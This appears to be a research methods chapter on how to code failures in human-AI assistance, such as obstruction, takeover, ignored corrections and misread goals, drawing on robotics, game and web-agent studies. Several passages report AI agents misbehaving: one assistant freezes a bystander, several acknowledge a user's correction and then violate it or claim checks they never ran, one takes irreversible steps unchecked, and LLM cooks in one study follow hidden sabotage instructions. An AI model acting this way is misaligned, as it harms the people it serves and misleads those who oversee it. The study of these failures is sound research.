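Predicting what people will do next is hard even with plenty of context. Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict whether a user was about to intervene, using the task history, the current web page and the agent's proposed action. They scored the models by F1, which penalises missed interventions and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect prediction. The best model reached 0.302, compared with 0.257 for a rule that predicted an intervention at every step. A coder who sees a player carry a plank towards a half-built row has a much easier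 question, but "cannot determine" should still be a common label.

### Opposing time on a robot arm

A program can search a log for moments that a coder should look at. In *shared autonomy*, where a person and a robot steer the same arm, it can look for moments when their commands conflict. Jonnavittula and colleagues blend the two commands as follows:

$$a = \beta \, a_R + (1-\beta) \, a_H$$

Here $a_H$ is the velocity that the person commands with the joystick, $a_R$ is the velocity that the robot's software proposes, and β is the robot's share of control, between 0 and 1. *Opposing time* is the fraction of the total time in which the dot product of the two commands is negative. For a recording with $T$ equal time steps, this is:

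$$\text{opposing time} = \frac{\text{number of steps with } a_H \cdot a_R < 0}{T}$$

The dot product is negative when the commands point more than 90 degrees apart. Suppose the person steers right, (1, 0), and the robot steers left and up, (−0.5, 1). The dot product is −0.5, so this step counts as opposed. If the robot steers straight up, (0, 1), the dot product is 0 and the step does not count, although the arm still leaves the person's course.

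Ten people used the arm to drop a lemon into a pan, pour soup and stir. On tasks the robot had already learned, opposing time was significantly lower with SARI than with CASA, an earlier method that also learns from demonstrations. For new tasks, Jonnavittula and colleagues reported completion time and the robot's confidence instead. Opposing time would have been useful there too, because a robot that mistakes a new task for an old one is especially likely to steer the wrong way. On the new tasks, CASA's confidence stayed close to its cap of 0.6, and people took longer with it than without any assistance.

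Opposing time can also fall because the person has given up fighting the robot. Someone who lets go of the joystick commands a velocity of zero, so the dot product is zero and the log shows no opposition. The share of time in which the person gives any input falls too. Jonnavittula and colleagues treat low values of both measures as signs of useful assistance, but giving up produces the same values. Opposing time also can't detect agent takeover, since a robot that races ahead in the direction the person wants never opposes them.

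Sustained opposition can stop the work entirely. In another test in the same paper, a participant tried to open a drawer using a robot programmed with only two possible goals, a notepad and some tape. The robot's software inferred with high confidence that the target was the notepad, which lay next to the drawer. The person kept steering towards the drawer while the robot steered towards the notepad, and the arm got stuck. A coder would mark this as an obstruction and record a misread goal as its cause.

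An older experiment suggests that a robot can get in the way even when it has the right goal. Javdani and colleagues had ten people, all with experience in robotics, pick up three objects by steering an arm with joysticks. One method helped only after predicting with enough confidence which object the person wanted. The other helped from the start by moving towards all the likely objects at once. With constant help, people finished faster and used the joysticks less, but they felt less in control. One participant wrote of the constant help, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". On a scale from 1 (preferring the cautious method) to 7 (preferring constant help), the average rating was 2.9, but this preference for the cautious method was not statistically significant.

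Javdani and colleagues plotted the dot product of the person's and the robot's commands for individual trials, five years before SARI used it to define opposing time. People who preferred the cautious method had often steered against the constant help. For one of them, the plots also show what the robot would have done if it had known the target, and the person sometimes opposed that too, probably because they wanted to reach the same object by a different route. If the codebook defines the goal as the object to pick up, this counts as obstruction without a misread goal.

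Another participant adapted to the constant help and let the robot do most of the moving. This participant never steered along one of the arm's three axes, because the robot always moved along it unaided. A coder who relied on the preceding actions would conclude that the participant had never meant to steer along that axis. A recording of the participant working alone, like the solo round in the building-game study, would give a better estimate of what they would have done without help.

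### Collisions and blocked players

In Overcooked, a program can count how often one cook tries to step into a cell that the other occupies. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, had 40 people play 35 one-minute games each, one for every combination of seven AI partners and five kitchens. They then calculated:

$$\text{collisions per delivery} = \frac{\text{blocked movement attempts}}{\text{dishes delivered}}$$

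The partner trained with the paper's own method had the fewest blocked attempts per delivery. Dividing by deliveries adjusts for the heavier traffic in a busy game, but it mixes obstruction with efficiency. Twelve blocked attempts give a value of 3 if the pair delivers four dishes and 6 if it delivers two. The value is undefined if the pair delivers nothing, which may be the worst outcome. The measure also doesn't show which cook was in the way, and it doesn't count the times a player waits for the other to move.

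Players notice such waits. Sarkar and colleagues asked participants, after two rounds with each partner, to rate their agreement with eight statements on a seven-point scale, including "The AI agent frequently blocked my progress." Written comments help show what players meant. One player stood with a plate, ready to collect a finished soup, while the AI stood in the way holding an onion it had nowhere to put. Another complained that the AI had blocked the plates for about seven seconds. If these players simply waited, a collision count would miss both obstructions, but a coder could mark and time them.

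None of the eight statements is directly about agent takeover. The closest is "The AI followed my lead when making decisions", but a player could disagree with it for many other reasons. The complaint about bots that rushed to do things themselves came from the comment box.

### How web users take back control

User takeover is easier to find in a log because the log records it as an action. Guo and colleagues built CowCorpus, a collection of 400 trajectories in which 20 people each did 20 tasks with a web agent. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, including one to find a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and the participants chose the other ten. The agent worked through each task step by step, and the user could pause it, act in its place and let it resume.

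An intervention, in their terms, is an unbroken run of steps by the user. For each user, they calculated four measures over all of that user's trajectories. Let $|\tau|$ be the number of steps in a trajectory τ, $|\tau_{human}|$ and $|\tau_{agent}|$ the numbers taken by the user and the agent, and $I(\tau)$ the number of interventions. The first two measures are:

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\sum_\tau I(\tau)}{\sum_\tau |\tau|} \qquad \text{intensity} = \frac{\sum_\tau |\tau_{human}|}{\sum_\tau |\tau_{agent}|}$$

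The third is the average position of the user's steps, where step $t$ of a trajectory has position $t/|\tau|$. The fourth is the handback rate:

$$\text{handback rate} = \frac{\text{interventions after which the agent acts again}}{\text{all interventions}}$$

In an invented task of ten steps, the agent takes steps 1 to 4, the user 5 and 6, the agent 7 and 8, and the user 9 and 10. The user intervenes twice in ten steps, so the frequency is 0.2. The user takes four steps and the agent six, so the intensity is 4/6 = 0.67. The average position of the user's steps is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.75. The agent acts again after only one of the two interventions, so the handback rate is 0.5.

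On the shared tasks, the agent took 7.1 steps on average and the user 1.6. On the tasks that people chose themselves, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. (The paper also gives a total of 1,476 user steps, but these averages imply about 500, and the reported intensities of 21.63% and 16.06% fit the lower figure.)

Guo and colleagues then used the four measures to sort the 20 users into groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They had set the number of groups at four.

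| Style | How often users step in | When | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom | Usually late | They tend to keep control and finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many steps | Fairly late | They alternate with the agent |
| Hands-off | Hardly ever | – | The agent does most tasks from start to finish |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | They consistently return control to the agent |

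The "Takeover" style comes closest to the code for user takeover, but the measures behind it can mislead. Late interventions tend to lower the handback rate whatever the user's reason, because they leave the agent little to do. A user who lets the agent fill a shopping basket and then clicks "pay" has a handback rate of zero for that task, and so does a user who gives up on the agent at the same point. The Takeover group also provides little evidence, with only 11 intervention steps in the data used to train the prediction models.

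To separate such cases, a coder needs to know why the user stepped in, and the participants' own accounts suggest what to look for. Some users were correcting errors, for example when the agent chose a location filter before it had finished searching for a product, or repeated the same useless action. Others stepped in over preferences, for example because the agent had ignored a limit such as "under $100", or because they had not thought to name a brand of toothpaste until the agent picked the wrong one. Users also stepped in to handle menus and captchas that the agent could not, or to stop it before it did something they could not undo.

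A user who solves a captcha and lets the agent continue has only helped, while one who stops the agent after repeated errors and finishes the task has taken over. The reasons for intervening should have their own set of codes, because a captcha or repeated errors can lead to either outcome.

None of the four measures can detect agent takeover. The web agent was supposed to do everything until the user stepped in, so the log doesn't record which parts of the task the user had wanted to do themselves. In the building game, a program could at least flag every block the assistant places next to one the person placed a few seconds earlier. Many of the flagged blocks would be welcome help, so a coder would have to sort them.

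### Empowerment as a formal counterpart

Obstruction reduces what a person can bring about. The formal measure of that is *empowerment*, which some designers train their assistants to maximise. Its central quantity is the *mutual information* between the person's next $T$ actions, $A$, and the resulting state, $S_T$, starting from state $s$:

$$I(A; S_T \mid s) = H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid A, s)$$

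The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the later state without knowing the person's actions, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after the observer learns them. The difference is large if different actions reliably lead to different states. Du and colleagues define empowerment as the maximum of this difference over all the ways the person might choose actions. Other researchers calculate it for one particular way of choosing.

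Suppose a person in an open room can move one cell north, south, east or west, and picks a direction at random. The four moves lead to four different cells, so the mutual information between the move and the resulting position is 2 bits. If an assistant freezes the person, every move has the same result and the value is 0. If the assistant blocks two directions, both of those moves leave the person standing still, and the value is 1.5 bits. But if it blocks only one direction, the value is still 2 bits, because staying in place is also a distinct result. The value is the same whether the blocked cell is an empty corner or the only way to the door the person wants. Calculating over more than one move would capture some of the loss, but not whether it matters to the person.

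Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, used this kind of measure to study people whom the assistant is not there to help. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a grid of 5 × 5 cells with walls and movable boxes, and trained the assistant to help only the user. Let $J_B(\pi)$ be the bystander's empowerment, summed over an episode with a discount for later steps, when the assistant follows policy π. The bystander's loss is:

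$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{ref}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant and $\pi_{ref}$ is a reference assistant, which acted at random in the experiments. The user and the bystander follow the same policies with either assistant, which makes the counterfactual explicit. If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

Yang and colleagues tested four types of assistant, each on 100 randomly generated grids. They trained one version of each type to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and act on it. The table gives the share of grids in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

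| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The training objective made a statistically significant difference only for the two more capable types. To explain the 96%, Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and that freezing the bystander removed it. An assistant trained on the user's empowerment already allowed for a bystander who moved at random, so it had less reason to freeze anyone.

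The team also watched runs from the layouts with the greatest disempowerment. One assistant stopped on top of the bystander's goal and stayed there. Another arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stood in it, and a third froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. A coder can label all three as obstruction, provided the codebook applies that code to people other than the helped person and records whose action the assistant obstructed.

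In the fourth case, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no use for that corner. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident, but the bystander was no worse off than with an assistant that did nothing. The rule for obstruction would not cover this case either, since the assistant neither put the box there nor stood in the way. Researchers who want to count such failures to help need a separate code.

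Empowerment, a measure of a person's influence over later states, is a poor guide to agent takeover. If an assistant finishes the wall that a person was building, the person can still walk around and place blocks elsewhere, so their empowerment may hardly change. But they have lost the chance to build that wall, and the measure gives no special weight to the work that someone wanted to do.

Ignoring the person's goal can be an advantage when the assistant is likely to guess it wrong. Du and colleagues placed a simulated person in the middle of a grid with a block on each side, and had an assistant move the blocks. An assistant that tried to infer the person's goal always succeeded when it had two candidate goals and one was correct. It succeeded in 50% of trials when every cell was a candidate, and in 55% when it had two candidates and both were wrong. An assistant that maximised the person's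 empowerment always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 when the goal-inferring assistant had two candidates and one was correct.

The failures happened when the assistant put a block on top of the person's goal. The person then waited beside the block, so the assistant received no further evidence and never moved the block. A coder who sees the obstruction can therefore miss the misread goal that caused it.

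Du and colleagues also tested the idea with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a craft between two flags. An AI copilot could change the player's commands but could not see the landing site. Players landed successfully in 17% of games with an ordinary copilot and in 33% with one also rewarded for an approximation of empowerment. On a seven-point scale, they also rated their agreement with a statement close to obstruction, "The copilot often overrode useful controls from me." The average was 5.35 for the ordinary copilot and 4.5 for the empowerment copilot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

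When Du and colleagues set the empowerment bonus too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, which kept the craft stable but could prevent it from landing. A coder would mark an obstruction each time the copilot overrode an attempt to descend, even though the copilot was doing what the bonus rewarded.

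## How can a coder recognise an ignored correction or a misread goal?

Coders can identify takeover and obstruction from who did what, and when. The labels "ignored correction" and "misread goal" also depend on what the assistant noticed and what it inferred the person wanted, which no recording shows directly. A codebook can still tie both labels to observable evidence by splitting each judgement into smaller ones.

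### Four decisions about a correction

For an ignored correction, the coder answers four questions in order:

1. Did the person make a corrective act?
2. Could the assistant perceive it?
3. Did the assistant then have an opportunity to act differently?
4. Did its behaviour change?

The label applies if the first three answers are yes and the fourth is no.

People correct an assistant in words, by undoing its work, by stopping it or by physically resisting it. A program can search for corrections made in words. *PersonaForge* (2026), a paper on simulating realistic users, counts a session as containing a correction if any message after the first matches a list that includes "wrong", "fix", "redo" and "not what I meant". Such a list finds candidates quickly, but it would also match a new request to "fix the login page", and it misses corrections that contain no complaint. In one session from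 *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, a user asked for a README update. The agent began running installation commands instead, so the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

That second message is a correction only because of its position in the exchange. Conversation analysts call this *third-position repair*, which *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) explains by citing Emanuel Schegloff's 1992 work. One speaker makes a request, the other responds in a way that shows how they understood it, and the first speaker then corrects the misunderstanding. Actions can follow the same sequence, as when an assistant places a block and the person breaks it. A workable rule is to count as a correction any message or action that responds to what the assistant has just done and conflicts with it.

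People correct errors in many ways. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*, Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues (2025) asked 42 people to direct a "trainee robot" as it sorted twelve items of clothing into four baskets. The robot was a human actor in mirrored sunglasses. With 26 of the participants, the actor deliberately made errors on six of the items. Some people spoke louder, repeated the instruction or added detail. Others explained the mistake ("I'm not a basket, this is a basket") or called out before the actor dropped an item in the wrong place. One gave up and picked up the item for the robot, which is a user takeover. Another apologised and asked, "can you please take it out of that basket?", a correction that a search for words such as "wrong" would miss.

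The reactions also weakened as the errors repeated. One participant laughed, smiled and bent towards the actor at the first error, but only smiled and said "ok" at the fourth. A coder who took that "ok" for approval would miss the error. Barnard and colleagues report no inter-rater reliability for their video codes, so their list of strategies is more useful to other researchers than their counts.

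The second decision depends on the assistant's inputs, so the coder needs a list of them. In the building game, the assistant receives the grid and the players' actions, so it cannot hear a player groan at an error. The coder should record the reaction under a separate code, because the person may still feel ignored. *RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi and colleagues, 2026), a study of a robotic cart that guides people to medical supplies, draws a similar distinction between errors from the system's perspective and errors from the user's. The robot may work as designed while the user experiences a failure. In incidents that Wang and colleagues coded as an intervention or handoff failure, such as the mass deletion of emails, the coder can learn only from the agent's own log when each order to stop reached it.

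For the third decision, the coder needs to know how long to wait. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted six language models in the middle of 165 web tasks with a message that added to, revised or withdrew part of the request. Success rose quickly over roughly the first ten actions after the message and then levelled off. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, had completed about 50% of the tasks ten actions after an addition, and 55% after thirty. A window of ten actions would therefore catch most successful adaptation in tasks like these. Researchers studying other kinds of assistant can set the window from pilot recordings.

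The window must also contain a situation where the correction applies. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to clean up temporary files before finishing. If the user says this after the last task of a session, the agent cannot comply until the next session.

### What counts as a change

A brief change in behaviour can look like an accepted correction, especially with robots. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a coffee mug too high above a table, so a person pushes the arm down. Many robot arms yield to the push but return to the planned path as soon as the person lets go, because their software treats the push as a disturbance. The coder should therefore judge the arm's path after the person lets go.

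An assistant's words can mislead in the same way. In an example from Zou and colleagues, a web agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start at a place called Randyland. In the failed run, the map page kept the old starting point, so the agent reported times for the wrong route. The times would still have been wrong if the agent had acknowledged the user's message.

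A correct result may not be due to the correction. Zou and colleagues ran every task a second time without the extra message. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 tasks after receiving an addition, and it also completed 21 of those tasks without it. When the message withdrew a detail from the request, the runs without it did even better.

Zhou and colleagues found the same problem with corrections from earlier sessions. From 32 long transcripts of work with coding agents, they collected 142 cases in which an agent violated a user's correction. They used some of these to write 19 new tasks with 29 checks, and the rest to build stores of past corrections. Six models with no access to past corrections still satisfied 31.6% of the checks. With Mem0, a tool that retrieves relevant memories, they satisfied 42.5%. Much of the compliance with Mem0 would probably have happened anyway. Coders therefore need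 to compare the assistant's behaviour before and after the correction, instead of only checking whether the later behaviour is right.

### Five levels of response

A yes-or-no answer to the fourth question leaves out differences that matter to the person. The table gives five levels instead, using the example of a wall that Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant built one block too tall.

| Level | What the assistant does | After the person breaks one surplus block |
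|---|---|---|
| Adopts and generalises | Applies the correction wherever it holds | Breaks the other surplus blocks and builds the next wall to the right height |
| Adopts once | Changes course only where the person corrected it | Stops adding to that wall, but builds the next one too tall |
| Acknowledges without change | Accepts the correction in words and carries on | In a version of the game with chat, writes "I'll lower the walls" and keeps adding to the top row |
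| Repeats the error | Does the same thing again without comment | Puts the block back |
| No opportunity | Has no chance to respond within the window | The game ends before its next action |

Only "acknowledges without change" and "repeats the error" count as ignored corrections. The assistant in the video broke the other surplus blocks, so it reached the top level for that house. The example does not show how it would have built another wall. If it had walked away and built nothing more, the coder could not have assigned any of these levels, because an assistant that had stopped working would look the same.

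The third level is common enough to need its own code. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, agents sometimes acknowledged a correction or repeated the rule in their plan, then delivered work that broke it. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for describing how agents behave on everyday tasks, has a similar code, "claimed not shown", for an agent that says it has rechecked its work when no recheck is visible. Its coders start at the first material correction and inspect the next substantive response. That rule is easy to apply consistently, but one response is usually not enough to distinguish the first two levels.

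The coder also needs to know the correction's scope to decide whether an assistant has generalised correctly. If the person broke the block to make room for a window, an assistant that lowers the whole wall has gone too far. Losey and colleagues met this problem with their robot arm. A person who pushes a mug lower may tilt it by accident, and a robot that learns from every aspect of the push will also learn to tilt mugs. The researchers therefore let the robot update only the feature the person was most likely trying to correct. A coder can judge the scope by consulting the blueprint, if there is one, or by looking for signs that the person is reversing the assistant's extra changes.

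People often repeat a correction. The coder should go through the four questions again for each repetition and link these passes, so that researchers can count how many corrections the person made before the assistant changed its behaviour.

### Coding what a correction contains

An assistant can do more with "the walls should be three blocks high" than with "no". In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) developed codes for this difference. Teams of four cooks, all controlled by language models, played a version of Overcooked with a chat channel. In three of the four conditions, one cook, Player 2, had hidden instructions to misbehave. It agreed to one job and did another, took over its teammates' jobs, or left half-prepared food on tables far from where the others needed it.

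In the games with a misbehaving cook, coders labelled every chat utterance on three dimensions. *Attribution* records whether the speaker directs the repair at Player 2 or at the situation. *Action orientation* records whether the utterance is diagnostic (describes what is wrong), prescriptive (asks for an action) or normative. *Locus* records whether the speaker is redirecting their own actions or somebody else's. Two annotators independently coded 81 randomly chosen episodes, and their agreement (κ) was 0.89 for attribution, 0.74 for action orientation and 0.81 for locus.

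Most disagreements about action orientation came from utterances that both describe a problem and request an action, such as "the pot is jammed, can you take over". With only one label available, one annotator can reasonably choose "diagnostic" and the other "prescriptive". Two yes/no codes would avoid this forced choice, one for whether the speaker says what is wrong and one for whether the speaker asks for an action. They would also preserve information needed for Heo and colleagues' later analysis, which depends on finding utterances that do several of these things at once.

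In that analysis, episodes were coded for utterances that named Player 2 and described the breakdown. When Player 2 broke its promises, such an utterance appeared in 61% of episodes, and the team's output recovered most clearly afterwards. When Player 2 misplaced food, a teammate named Player 2 in 97% of episodes, but an utterance that also described the breakdown appeared in 31%. The teammates mostly repeated bare requests, and in 64 of those 90 episodes the same request appeared at least twice with no new information.

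These codes describe what the cooks said when making corrections and cannot measure how well Player 2 responded. Hidden instructions fixed Player 2's behaviour, so the team could recover only by working around it. A coder applying the five levels would often mark Player 2 as "acknowledges without change", because it gave replies such as "Got it, I'll handle it right away" and then did something else. But the experimenters built that result into the game, so it is weak evidence of how other assistants respond to people.

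The experiment is also a reason not to treat every correction as proof of an error. When Heo and colleagues told the cooks to identify who was causing breakdowns, the cooks blamed one another for ordinary delays even in games where nobody was misbehaving. Output in those games fell from 8.0 soups to 5.0.

### Evidence for a misread goal

To label a misread goal, a coder needs evidence of what the person wanted and of what the assistant was pursuing instead. The codebook should require the coder to name a wrong goal that explains the assistant's actions better than the right one does. For example, if a person wants lemons and the assistant passes three lemons to reach plums, "collect plums" is the better explanation. Collecting one plum on the way to a lemon may be an accident.

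The example comes from a game in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019). A person and an assistant moved around a 5 × 5 grid containing ten pieces of fruit. The experimenters told the person which fruit to collect, and the assistant had to work this out from the person's movements. The pair gained 1 point for each correct piece and lost 1 for each wrong piece, and a game lasted ten steps. Ten people each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 alone.

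In 12% of the games with an assistant, or about 24 of 200, the assistant always collected the wrong fruit. People with assistants scored 4.2 points on average, compared with 3.8 for people alone and 4.6 for assistants playing with the artificial partner they had trained with. When Woodward and colleagues excluded the games with the wrong fruit, the average for people with assistants rose to 4.7, statistically equivalent to the artificial pairs. The assistants therefore coordinated well with people when they had the right goal, and the loss came from misreading it. Judging by the averages, pairs in the misread games scored far less than people did alone.

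Woodward and colleagues could separate the two problems because they assigned the goal themselves and had only two goals to distinguish. Their strict rule would have excluded an assistant that collected two wrong pieces and then switched to the right fruit, so the 12% leaves out misreadings that the assistant corrected during the game.

Outside such experiments, researchers can ask the person afterwards. Batra and colleagues had 41 people retrieve items with the medical cart, then watch recordings of their own trials and report how they had felt and how they would have liked the robot to recover. They did not ask what people had wanted at each point, but researchers could use the same procedure to do so. The recording would help people remember, but it could also suggest a goal they did not have at the time. For example, some web users in Huq and colleagues' *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction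 in Web Agents* named a brand of toothpaste only after the agent had picked the wrong one. They might later say that they had wanted their usual brand all along. It is safer to also ask people to write down their goal before the task and compare the two answers.

Researchers who have only the recording must infer the goal from the person's request, actions and any objections. They usually rely most on objections, so they can easily miss a misreading that the person let pass. For instance, Tang and colleagues' count of misread intentions in programming sessions covers only those that developers objected to.

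### Ruling out other explanations

An assistant can do something the person doesn't want without having misread the goal, most obviously when the person changes their mind. Coders should judge each action against what the person had expressed by that point. In Zou and colleagues' revision tasks, the user makes a mistaken request and later corrects it, so an agent that follows the original request until then has done nothing wrong. A change of mind usually contradicts the earlier request, whereas the user who wanted the README update repeated it. Real changes of mind will often be harder to spot than those in the experiment, where a language model wrote the messages and the researchers checked that an agent could not solve the task correctly without them.

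The person may also have given too little information. Tang and colleagues attributed 44.10% of the breakdowns they labelled as misread intent to an underspecified instruction. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) instead leaves failures that reflect a genuine absence of information off its list of agent failures. This rule is fair to the agent, but a coder who follows it must be careful about what counts as absent. For example, the paper does count it as an agent failure when the user confirms only one of several items in an order and the agent takes an irreversible step without checking the rest, although it could have asked.

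In a study of assistance, it makes sense to use the label "misread goal" whenever the assistant acted on a wrong idea of the user's goal, and to record missing information as the cause where that applies. The coder should also note whether the assistant could have asked the user, so that researchers can count the misreadings that a question might have prevented.

Slips are a particular problem with joysticks and other physical controls. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) describes a system that distinguishes the physical action a person intended from the one the interface measured, and corrects commands that seem unintended. Ten people who tested it finished their tasks faster and felt less frustrated with this help. The best sign of a slip is that the person reverses their own command before the robot has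 had time to do much. A robot that briefly follows a slip has misread the goal only if it takes the slip as evidence of a new goal and keeps heading there after the person has steered back.

Finally, the assistant may have understood the goal and failed to carry it out. In the laundry study, the actor sometimes dropped clothes on the edge of a basket, which suggests clumsiness if it was the right basket. Clothes in the middle of the wrong basket suggest a misunderstanding. Batra and colleagues' cart is a harder case because it directed people to the wrong drawer, a failure designed to represent several possible causes. The robot might have misheard the request, for example, or heard it correctly but had the wrong location for the item. Video of the wrong drawer lighting up looks the same in both cases, but the coder can tell them apart if the robot repeats the item's name aloud or its log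 records the item. The next attempt can also help, because an assistant that understood the goal will usually try again for the same target.

Zhou and colleagues found agents that recognised a user's preference but treated it as less important than finishing the task. These cases don't fit the description of either an ignored correction or a misread goal. Coders can identify them only if the agent writes down its reasoning, and even then the written reasoning may not be what determined its actions.

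### Should coders see the true goal?

When researchers know the goal, they have to decide whether to show it to the coders. Showing it can make the coding more accurate. Without the blueprint, a coder watching the building game can't tell that a wall is too tall until the person breaks a block, and the person may never do so. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why people struggle to give feedback to chatbots, one participant described giving up on feedback if the AI "gets basic things wrong more than twice". Coders who rely on objections would therefore miss more misreadings once the person has lost patience with the assistant.

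The argument against telling coders the recorded goal is that people tend to overestimate how predictable something was once they know how it turned out. A coder who knows that the person wanted lemons may see their first step to the left as an obvious move towards a lemon, even if a plum was equally close. The coder would then blame the assistant for missing evidence it never had. The recorded goal can also be wrong, for instance if a player misreads the blueprint or decides that the house would look better with a taller wall.

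The two kinds of error arise at different points, so coders can avoid most of them by working in two passes. In the first pass, they see only what the assistant could observe up to the moment it acted, and write down what they think the person wants. In Woodward and colleagues' game, this would mean hiding from the coders everything more than about two cells away from the assistant, because it could not see further. In the second pass, they see the person's actual goal and the rest of the episode. When the assistant pursued the wrong goal, the coders' first guess helps explain why.

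| Coder's guess before seeing the goal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The right goal | The assistant had enough evidence and misread it |
| The same wrong goal as the assistant | The person's behaviour was misleading, or the person gave too little information |
| No clear guess | The assistant acted before it had enough evidence |

The procedure takes longer, and a coder's guess is an imperfect guide to what the assistant could have inferred. A coder knows that houses usually have doors, for example, while an assistant may have learned from thousands of games how these particular houses look. Several coders should make the first guess independently, and researchers should keep both sets of labels so that readers can see how much the true goal changed them. If time is short, it is better to show coders the goal when measuring how often the assistant was wrong, and to hide it when judging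 whether the assistant should have known better.

### Why coders need "cannot determine"

Some events will remain unclear after all these checks, and without an "unclear" code, coders have to guess. Suppose coders examine 100 suspected misreadings and find 40 clear cases, 35 with another clear explanation and 25 they cannot settle. If they have to guess on those 25, the reported share of misreadings could be anywhere from 40% to 65%. With an "unclear" code, the researcher can report that range.

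The automatic checks built by Zhou and colleagues return one of four results: satisfied, violated, not applicable or unknown. They return "unknown" when the evidence is insufficient, and the system does not treat that result as compliance. The distinction between the last two results is also useful for human coders. A coder can use "no opportunity" (not applicable) when the situation clearly never came up again, and "cannot determine" (unknown) when it may have come up but the recording doesn't settle what happened.

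Coders might use the code to avoid difficult decisions. A codebook can discourage this by requiring them to name the missing evidence, such as the assistant's inputs, the person's goal or what happened after the recording ended. Researchers can then collect that evidence in the next study, for example by logging what the assistant received or asking people to state their goals in advance.

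## Which episodes should be coded?

Coding is so slow that a team with 2,000 recordings will usually read a few hundred at most. The choice depends on what the team wants to learn. To find out what kinds of failure occur, it should look where failures are likely, and one clear case is enough to start a code. To estimate how often a failure occurs, it needs a sample in which every episode had a known chance of selection.

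A sample that works well for finding kinds of failure can be useless for estimating how common they are. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) derived 23 kinds of failure from 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. They then showed 73 experienced users written scenarios of these failures and asked which ones they had experienced. The rankings from Reddit and from the users were practically unrelated (a correlation of 0.031, where 1 would mean the same order). Agents that kept running without making progress accounted for 15.4% of the failures on Reddit, the largest share, while excessive flattery or apology accounted for only 1.3%. Yet 13 of the 16 users who were asked about flattery had experienced it. The two measures are not directly comparable, because someone who has met a failure once counts the same in the survey as someone who meets it daily. Even so, the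 Reddit counts are clearly a poor guide to what users experience, and Mittal and colleagues used the posts only to find failures.

### Five ways to choose

| Design | How the team chooses episodes | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Gives every episode the same chance | Estimating rates |
| Stratified | Divides the episodes into groups and draws at random from each | Estimating rates while including enough rare or difficult cases |
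| Flag-triggered | Takes episodes that a log measure marks as suspicious | Finding examples of a failure that is already known |
| Contrast pairs | Matches two episodes by task or person that differ in assistant or outcome | Finding what separates good help from bad |
| Theoretical | Picks each new batch to settle questions that the last one raised | Developing and refining codes |

A random sample is the simplest way to estimate how often something occurs, but it contains few examples of anything rare. Stratifying the sample by category fixes this. For *OpenClawBench* (2026), a collection of agent runs, reviewers checked event labels from both common and rare categories because a random check would have consisted mostly of frequent, easy cases.

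Flags, such as a high share of opposing time on a robot arm, lead coders to many examples quickly. They find only what the formula anticipates, however. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, examined 107 sessions with a business-analysis agent and found some problem in 55 of them. Flags for technical failures, such as an answer that never arrived, picked out only 6 of the 55, so a team that read only flagged sessions would have missed 89%. (The sample contained extra difficult sessions and these are raw counts, so the percentage may differ for the agent's sessions as a whole.)

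Contrast pairs need planning because someone has to run the same task more than once. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues collected runs by 21 combinations of language model and supporting software on the same command-line tasks. They kept 1,794 runs, 610 of them successful, on 89 tasks, so a reader can compare a success with a failure on the same task. To keep the runs comparable, they dropped the other 151 tasks, for which some combinations had no complete run. The failure rates therefore describe only the 89 tasks and may be too low for the full set if runs on harder tasks crashed more often.

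In theoretical sampling, a method from grounded theory, coders use what they have coded so far to choose what to read next. If they can't agree whether an assistant that removes blocks is obstructing the player or tidying up, they look for more episodes in which the assistant removes blocks. Mittal and colleagues used a similar approach, building a first codebook from 120 posts and then having a language model search larger and larger samples for failures the codebook did not cover. This added six categories, about a quarter of the final 23. Such a search can stop at saturation, when new episodes no longer produce new codes, but the share of episodes under each code is then a poor estimate of how common that behavior is, because the team looked for unusual episodes.

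It also helps to set some episodes aside before discovery starts. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), a scheme for labelling what customer-service agents do, sealed 20 of 456 trajectories and used none of them to decide on codes. It drew its first discovery sample with a recorded hash procedure, which turns each episode's identifier into a scrambled number. This lets others repeat the draw and stops researchers from picking their favourites. Because the scheme separated trajectories but not tasks, 16 of the 26 tasks in a later batch of 32 trajectories had already appeared in earlier batches, so that batch only partly tested how the codes handle new tasks.

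### Harm inside successful episodes

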